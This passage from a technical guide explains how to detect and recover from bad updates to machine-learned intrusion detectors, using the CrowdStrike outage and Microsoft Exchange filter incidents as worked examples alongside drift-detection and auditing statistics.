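According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed Windows computers around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million. Withdrawing the file did not restore machines that had already crashed, and it took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors to come back online.

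CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new rules that used 21 input values when the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed this because their rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. The July update did require that value, and the computer crashed when the software tried to read it. A validation program had checked the update as if all 21 values would be supplied, and had approved it.

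CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It released the detection rules without those stages, relying on a stress test from March, the validation program and four earlier releases that had worked. After the crash, it introduced staged deployment for the rules, starting with a small test group and pausing to collect data before each wider release. It also gave customers more control over when they received updates. If a first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, the crash would have hit about 85,000 computers before anyone had to decide on the next stage.

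A staged release is less effective at revealing missed attacks than extra false alarms. If the first stage covers 5% of the running example's traffic, the new model processes about 5,000 events a day, of which five are attacks, and normally raises about five false alarms. A threefold rise in false alarms would be obvious within days. But if recall dropped from 95% to 70%, the model would miss only about one more attack a day, and probably nobody would notice. The team therefore has to insert seeded attacks at each stage, covering the types that matter most, and delay the wider release until it has enough results.

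Before the first stage begins, the team should also store the incumbent with its preprocessing, calibration and thresholds, and practise restoring the whole set. If the old model received features scaled for its successor, it would have the same handicap as the challengers in the first experiments by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues.

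## Detecting a bad update in operation and responding to it

An update can pass every test before release and still go wrong weeks later, because the traffic changes or because small errors build up over several updates. By then nearly all the evidence is unlabelled. The detector in the running example judges 100,000 events a day, and one analyst can check about 80. A team therefore needs signals that can be computed without labels to show where to look, and analyst checks on a small number of events to establish whether the detector has got worse.

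### Testing the traffic itself

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of one feature in two periods. For each value, it calculates the share of events at or below that value in each period. Its result is the largest difference between the two shares. If 60% of last month's connections lasted one second or less but 45% of today's did, the result is at least 0.15.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole events. It needs a function that scores how similar two events are, and it combines three averages:

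MMD² = similarity within the old sample + similarity within the new sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

With averages of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.18. It would be close to zero if the two samples came from the same traffic. MMD can detect changes in how features combine. Suppose a company's servers send large backups at night and its staff send small files by day. If the large transfers move to the daytime and an equal number of small ones move to the night, separate KS tests on size and time detect no change, but MMD can detect the new combination.

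Neither test can distinguish a harmless change, such as a new service that the detector handles well, from new traffic that the detector misclassifies. In experiments by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, the strength of a drift signal barely predicted the benefit of updating, so an alarm is a reason to label some of the changed traffic, but not to retrain immediately.

Neither test involves the model, so neither can detect a bad update when traffic is unchanged. Both can also miss new attacks. With 100,000 events in each sample, a KS statistic of about 0.006 is significant at the 5% level, so the test reacts to trivial changes in benign traffic. Yet a campaign that adds 100 attacks a day can move the statistic by only about 0.001. Testing each service separately helps, since 100 attacks are a larger share of 2,000 remote logins than of 100,000 events of every kind. *Empirical Analysis of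 Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, a 2026 University of Toronto study by Yang, Lie and Papernot, showed that drift monitors can themselves be evaded or poisoned.

*Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues) describes a monitor that tracks how much the model relies on each feature. One version shuffles a feature's values among the events in a batch and counts how many predictions change, which requires no labels. If shuffling connection length used to change 10% of predictions and now changes 4%, that feature's importance has fallen by 60%. The monitor averages these changes in importance over the leading features and raises an alarm when the average shifts.

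Drago and colleagues tested it on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a benchmark from 1999, arranged so that the traffic changed suddenly and later changed back. The monitor detected the changes after a slight delay, and the system then requested labels only during short retraining periods, for 5.4% of events in all. One adaptive model was 96.6% accurate with these labels and 98.9% accurate with every label, so it made about three times as many errors with the smaller set. The test doesn't show how well the monitor detects gradual changes, which are harder to detect than sudden ones. The monitor would also raise no alarm if the model classified a new attack as benign using the same features as before.

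### Scores, alerts and referrals

The distribution of scores can reveal a bad update even if the traffic is unchanged. If the number of events with an attack probability above 0.90 doubles overnight after an update, the new model is the likely cause. A healthy change has an explanation outside the model, such as a penetration test that raises scores for three days on the machines involved. The distribution does not reveal attacks that the model confidently dismisses, because they score near zero, as do almost 100,000 harmless events.

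Alert counts have a similar weakness, because extra false alarms can offset a drop in correct ones. In the running example, the 195 daily alarms would vary by about 14 either way through chance alone, so the rise to 370 after the decay described earlier would be obvious. But if recall fell to 70% while the false-positive rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.125%, the detector would raise 70 correct alarms and 125 false ones. The total would still be 195, although the detector would miss six times as many attacks.

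Alert counts can be misleading, as a laboratory test at a college in Vietnam shows. Tang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest*, trained a network detector that reached an F1 of 0.97 on a public benchmark. On recorded laboratory traffic, it caught one of 105 attacks, and it raised no alerts in five further one-minute attack sessions. It also flagged 439 of 2,375 flows in ordinary traffic from a few laptops, phones and a tablet. Nobody had labelled that traffic, so the number of false alarms is unknown, but someone watching only the alert count would have thought the ordinary traffic more dangerous than the five attack sessions.

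The cause was a move from benchmark traffic to a different network, not a bad update, and the tests were small. But Tang and colleagues also ran the signature-based detector Suricata on the same traffic, and it caught an average of 87% of the attacks in the five sessions. It is easy to notice when a learned detector stops raising alarms while a signature detector continues to, but this comparison works only for attacks that have signatures.

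Referral rates are harder to interpret. Fewer referrals can mean that the model has learned to handle traffic it used to find difficult, or that it has become overconfident. More referrals can mean that it correctly recognises unfamiliar traffic. Herzog and colleagues reset their threshold every month and still track how far the referral rate drifts from its quota.

### Comparing the detector with an older version

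A team can also keep the last verified model running silently alongside its successors and count the events they classify differently. After a good update, most of these events come from the traffic the update was meant to handle, and analysts who check a sample find that the new model is usually right. A bad update produces a group of events that the old model flags and the new one does not, like the data theft cases in the previous section.

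The older model used for comparison should stay the same through several updates. If each monthly update loses 3% of the known attacks that its predecessor caught, each new model will look much like the previous month's, but after a year about 31% of the attacks the original model caught will be missed. Some growth in disagreement between the frozen model and the newest one is normal because the frozen model is going out of date.

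The size of the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe a rule that accepts an update if the two models disagree on at least 15% of flows. Meeting that threshold shows that the update would change many decisions, but a disastrous update would easily meet it too. Disagreement also can't reveal an attack that both models miss, and both are likely to miss a new technique because they share much of their training data.

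### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy on new events without labelling them. The method sets a confidence threshold using labelled events that the model did not train on. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 such events wrong, and exactly 50 have a confidence below 0.80. The threshold is then 0.80. If 120 of the next month's 1,000 events fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The estimate holds as long as the number of events below the threshold stays close to the number of errors, even if they are not the same events.

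A related method, difference of confidences (DoC), estimates accuracy from the change in average confidence. In its simplest form, it subtracts the drop in average confidence from the earlier accuracy. If accuracy was 95% and average confidence has since dropped from 0.96 to 0.90, the estimate is 89%.

Either estimate should drop when unfamiliar traffic arrives and recover once the model has learned it from correct labels. If it stays low, something is wrong. However, both estimates rely on the model's confidence, so they fail when that confidence is misplaced. After a few rounds of self-poisoning, a model may become more confident about attacks it has learned to classify as benign, which raises the estimates even as accuracy falls. If only 30 of 1,000 events now have confidence below 0.80, ATC estimates accuracy at 97%, even if the true figure is 88%.

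Rare attacks cause another problem because both methods estimate accuracy, not recall. In the running example, a fall in recall from 95% to 70% lowers accuracy by only 0.025 percentage points, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy would barely change.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues gave each model 512 labelled events at training time and used ATC's estimates to choose between the old and updated models. In five of six test conditions, balanced accuracy was within half a percentage point of that achieved by a gate with 32 fresh labels. These results support using ATC to compare two models without fresh labels. But half of the events in the test streams were attacks, so the results don't support relying on ATC to confirm that a detector still catches rare attacks.

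### Tracking errors on labelled events

The drift detection method (DDM) works on a sequence of labelled events. After n labels it calculates the error rate p and its standard deviation,

s = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and remembers the point at which p + s was lowest. It signals drift when p + s rises above the error rate at that point plus three of its standard deviations. If the error rate reached its low of 5% after 1,000 labels, s was 0.7% and the limit is about 7.1%. If the detector then starts getting 20% of events wrong, DDM needs about 100 more labels to signal it.

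ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. When the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the older part.

These methods depend heavily on the supply of labels. When Drago and colleagues gave ADWIN the true label of every event, it detected the sudden changes in NSL-KDD. KSWIN, a detector that applies the KS test to older and newer errors, was faster but raised a false alarm. In the comparison by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, ADWIN rarely signalled a change at its default settings. It received only eight labels for each window of 128 flows, which may also have limited its performance.

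On a real network, which events are labelled matters as much as how many. A team should track the share of checked blocks that turned out to be wrong and, separately, the share of known attacks that the detector missed, rather than the overall error rate, which is as uninformative as accuracy.

In *Managing Concept Drift in Online Intrusion Detection Systems with Active Learning*, Camarda, De Paola and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by checking for drift only on the events the model is least certain about. Their system signals drift when accuracy on those events drops below a set limit. They reason that a model should be less certain about traffic from a changed source. That is often true, and they report good results on KDD CUP'99, the original version of NSL-KDD. But, as with uncertainty sampling in general, the sample leaves out any attack that the detector confidently classifies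 as benign.

Random search is a slow way to find real attacks to label. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues note that finding one takes about 1/b inspections, where b is the base rate of attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is 1,000 events, or 12.5 working days for an analyst who checks 80 a day. In their simulation, starting from existing alerts reduced the search effort by a factor of five to eight, but analysts can't use such a search to count the attacks that raised no alert.

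### Seeded attacks and random audits

Seeded attacks avoid this search because the team already knows they are attacks. Suppose a detector's recall was 95%, and it misses ten of 60 seeded attacks in one week. If recall were still 95%, about three misses would be expected, and the probability of ten or more would be about 0.0007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Measured recall is 83%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 92%. The team can be confident that recall for these attacks has fallen, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

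An audit of automatic blocks works in the same way. If the detector assigns its blocks an average attack probability of 99%, analysts who check 100 at random should find about one mistake. If the 99% figure were correct, the probability of finding six or more would be about 0.0005. If they do find six, the 95% interval for the true share of correct blocks is about 87% to 98%, so the team should stop relying on the 99% figure even before it knows the right one.

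Sampling dismissed events gives only a loose estimate of recall. As an earlier section showed, finding no attacks among 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged events is still consistent with an attack rate of 0.1%, or about 100 missed attacks a day. The detector in the running example catches 95 a day, so its recall could be anywhere from 49% to 100%. Ruling out a recall below 90% would take about 28,000 checks with no attacks found, or 354 working days for one analyst. Even a healthy detector would probably fail this test, because at 95% recall a sample of that size contains one or two missed attacks on average.

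Random audits alone therefore cannot show that recall is intact. They are still worth doing on a small scale because they can reveal a kind of attack that nobody thought to seed.

Seeded attacks show only how well a detector catches similar attacks. Tang and colleagues staged five sessions, and Suricata's results varied widely with the attacks included. It caught all the traffic from a tool that bombards a web server with trial requests, but only 68% when the session also included a port scan. It caught 95% of a port scan on its own and 73% of a session that combined scanning with password guessing. A team that seeded only the simple versions would have overestimated how well its detector worked.

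The team should therefore vary the tools and timing, add techniques from recent real attacks, and score each important attack type separately, as with the limit on dismissals. Seeded attacks should also pass through the same sensors as other traffic, so they can expose a fault in the data feed. The team must keep them out of the training data, or the detector may learn to recognise the tests.

### False alarms from repeated testing

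A team that runs enough tests will get alarms even when the detector is working well. Kitsune, the detector from the first section, computes 115 features per packet. A daily KS test on each, at the 5% level, would produce about six false alarms a day on stable traffic. Dividing the 5% level by 115 reduces this to about one every 20 days. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues required three alarms in a row before proposing an update, then ignored further alarms for ten windows.

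The same applies to seeded attacks. If a team inserts 60 a week and treats eight or more misses as an alarm, a detector with 95% recall will trigger the alarm in about 1% of weekly tests. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Repeating the test with 60 fresh attacks after each alarm, and acting only if the detector fails both tests, cuts the yearly chance of acting on a false alarm to about 0.5%. If recall has fallen to 80%, the detector fails both tests 87% of the time. A fall to 90% is harder to detect, since the detector fails the first test only a quarter of the time.

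An alarm at ten misses needs less confirmation, because a year of weekly tests would produce one by chance only about 4% of the time. After such an alarm, the team should reduce the detector's autonomy at once and then repeat the test.

### From symptoms to causes

Restoring an older model fixes a bad update but not a faulty sensor, so the team needs at least a provisional diagnosis. The table gives the most likely cause of some common patterns.

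| Symptoms | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Input tests raise alarms, and both the current model and the frozen one make more errors | Drift | Label a sample of the traffic that changed |
| Inputs are stable, but after an update the detector misjudges one service or type of attack | Label errors | Recheck the labels for that group and trace their source |
| Misses grow over several updates while confidence rises and referrals fall | Self-poisoning | Find out how many of the "benign" labels for the missed attacks came from the model itself |
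| Higher scores still mean more attacks, but blocks are right less often than stated | Lost calibration | Compare stated and observed attack rates in each band of scores |
| Alerts jump or stop at one sensor, and some features are missing or constant | Broken data feed | Compare the sensor's event count with raw traffic and with other tools |

These patterns overlap. A change in the base rate is a form of drift, and its main symptom is lost calibration. A label error can start self-poisoning, which continues after someone corrects the original label.

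A broken feed is worth ruling out first because the check is quick. Tang and colleagues point out that a network switch with too much traffic to copy to the sensor will drop some of it, leaving less for both the learned detector and the signature detector to examine. Both then raise fewer alerts, and the network appears safer. A software update that changes connection times from seconds to milliseconds is just as harmful but leaves the number of events unchanged. The KS test is good at catching faults like this because they shift a feature's values far more than ordinary drift does.

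### Responding in the right order

Suppose a detector has blocked every connection it flagged. Twenty days after an update, a seeded test shows that its recall has fallen to 70%, and audits indicate a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

The team should first stop the detector from learning, because each further update could train on the current model's mistakes and would change the evidence. The detector can keep collecting events, but none should enter the training data. The team also needs copies of the current model, its settings and its recent decisions to investigate the cause.

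Next, the team should let the detector take fewer actions on its own, but keep detection running. The detector now raises 370 alarms a day, and reviewing them all would occupy nearly five analysts full time. If the team has only two, it can keep automatic blocking for events that a signature or the frozen model also flags, and send the most serious of the rest to analysts. For actions that are easy to undo, it can switch to the temporary isolation described earlier.

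The third step is to restore the last verified model, together with its preprocessing, calibration and thresholds. This may not be the previous version, because self-poisoning can take several updates to become visible. If the team has recorded its seeded attacks, it can replay them through the stored versions without using analyst time. With twelve monthly versions, a binary search finds the last good one in about four tests, provided that performance stayed low once it dropped. The team must then check the restored model on current traffic. If the cause was drift, the old model may be no better, and the team will have to rely on rules and analysts until it trains a new one on correct labels.

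Once the detector has stopped making new mistakes, the team can reverse the old ones. Over the twenty days it blocked about 6,000 legitimate connections and 1,400 attacks, so lifting every block at once would let attackers back in. Instead, the team can rescore the blocked events with the restored model and release those that now look harmless after a quick check, starting with the people and systems most disrupted. This requires a log of which model version took each action.

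The team should look for the missed attacks next, or earlier if a second group of analysts is available. The faulty model dismissed about 30 attacks a day for twenty days, or 600 in all. A restored model with 95% recall would flag up to 25 of each day's 30, along with up to 100 harmless events. Over the twenty days, that is up to 2,500 events to review, or about 31 days of work for one analyst. Confirmed attacks shorten the search, because the team can look for other activity from the same addresses and accounts. Finding the roughly 100 attacks that the restored model also misses will require other methods.

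Then the team should remove the bad training data, including every pseudo-label from the faulty versions and any label from a source that proved unreliable. They should also recheck analysts' verdicts from the same period, since analysts who saw the detector's "benign" verdict may have accepted it. They should put the newly discovered attacks back with correct labels. Deleting records doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, so the team has to retrain from the last clean version of the data.

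Finally, learning and autonomous action can resume, but only under written conditions. The team should have found and fixed the cause and put the new model through the usual release tests. It should also collect new evidence on recall. At most one miss in 46 seeded attacks would give 95% confidence that recall on such attacks is at least 90%, but a detector with a true recall of 95% would pass that test only about a third of the time. Allowing at most 12 misses in 200 seeded attacks gives the same confidence, and the same detector would pass about 80% of the time. The team can then restore autonomous actions one at a time, starting with the easiest to undo.

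### Failures in Microsoft's email filter

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, uses a learned model to filter out risky messages. In April 2025, the model treated legitimate mail as spam in two incidents within days of each other. The filter acts automatically on a score similar to that of a network intrusion detector.

The first failure lasted from 22 to 24 April and mainly affected messages with links to Adobe's website, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. ANY.RUN, an outside service that analyses suspicious files and links, recorded a sharp rise in submissions of Adobe document links and traced it to Microsoft's security software, which was wrongly flagging them as malicious. Microsoft fixed the problem by reprocessing the affected links. By then users had uploaded to ANY.RUN more than a thousand Adobe files with sensitive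 data from hundreds of companies, and the service made the analyses private to stop the leak. A plan for reversing wrong actions therefore has to cover what people did in response to a false alarm as well as what the filter did.

The second failure began on 25 April, less than a day after the first had ended, and affected messages from Gmail. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that users noticed it the same day. On 30 April an administrator, janakkhadka, wrote on a Microsoft forum, in *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, that the filter was labelling legitimate messages "High Confidence Phish" and that the same message would reach one recipient but be quarantined for another. janakkhadka added that the incident had not at first appeared on the page where Microsoft reports faults to customers. Digitpatrox reports that on 1 May, six days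 after the failure began, Microsoft announced that it had gone back to the previous working version of the model.

Microsoft said of both failures that the messages resembled those used in spam attacks. This describes the mistake without explaining why the model began to make it, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was drift, bad labels or something else. The return to the earlier version at least suggests that an update caused the Gmail failure.

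A longer incident in February 2026 looked much the same to users but had a different cause. In its incident notice, *EX1227432*, Microsoft blames an updated rule for detecting malicious links, which it doesn't describe as a learned model. According to the news report *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), the fault affected thousands of legitimate links and lasted from 5 to 12 February.

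Besides correcting the rule, Microsoft had to release the quarantined messages and confirm that the legitimate links were no longer blocked, according to Ubiratã Online's *Exchange Online flags legitimate emails as phishing*. Microsoft advised administrators to leave their protection switched on, watch the quarantine folders, and report false positives to help retrain its filters, according to Geo News' *Microsoft's email security update sparks global communication issues*. Those reports are training labels, so they need the same checks as any other labels.

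In all three incidents the filter blocked too much, and people noticed because they were missing mail or couldn't open links. Even so, the Gmail failure took six days to fix and the faulty rule took seven. If a filter had begun to let attacks through instead, its users would have had much less to report.
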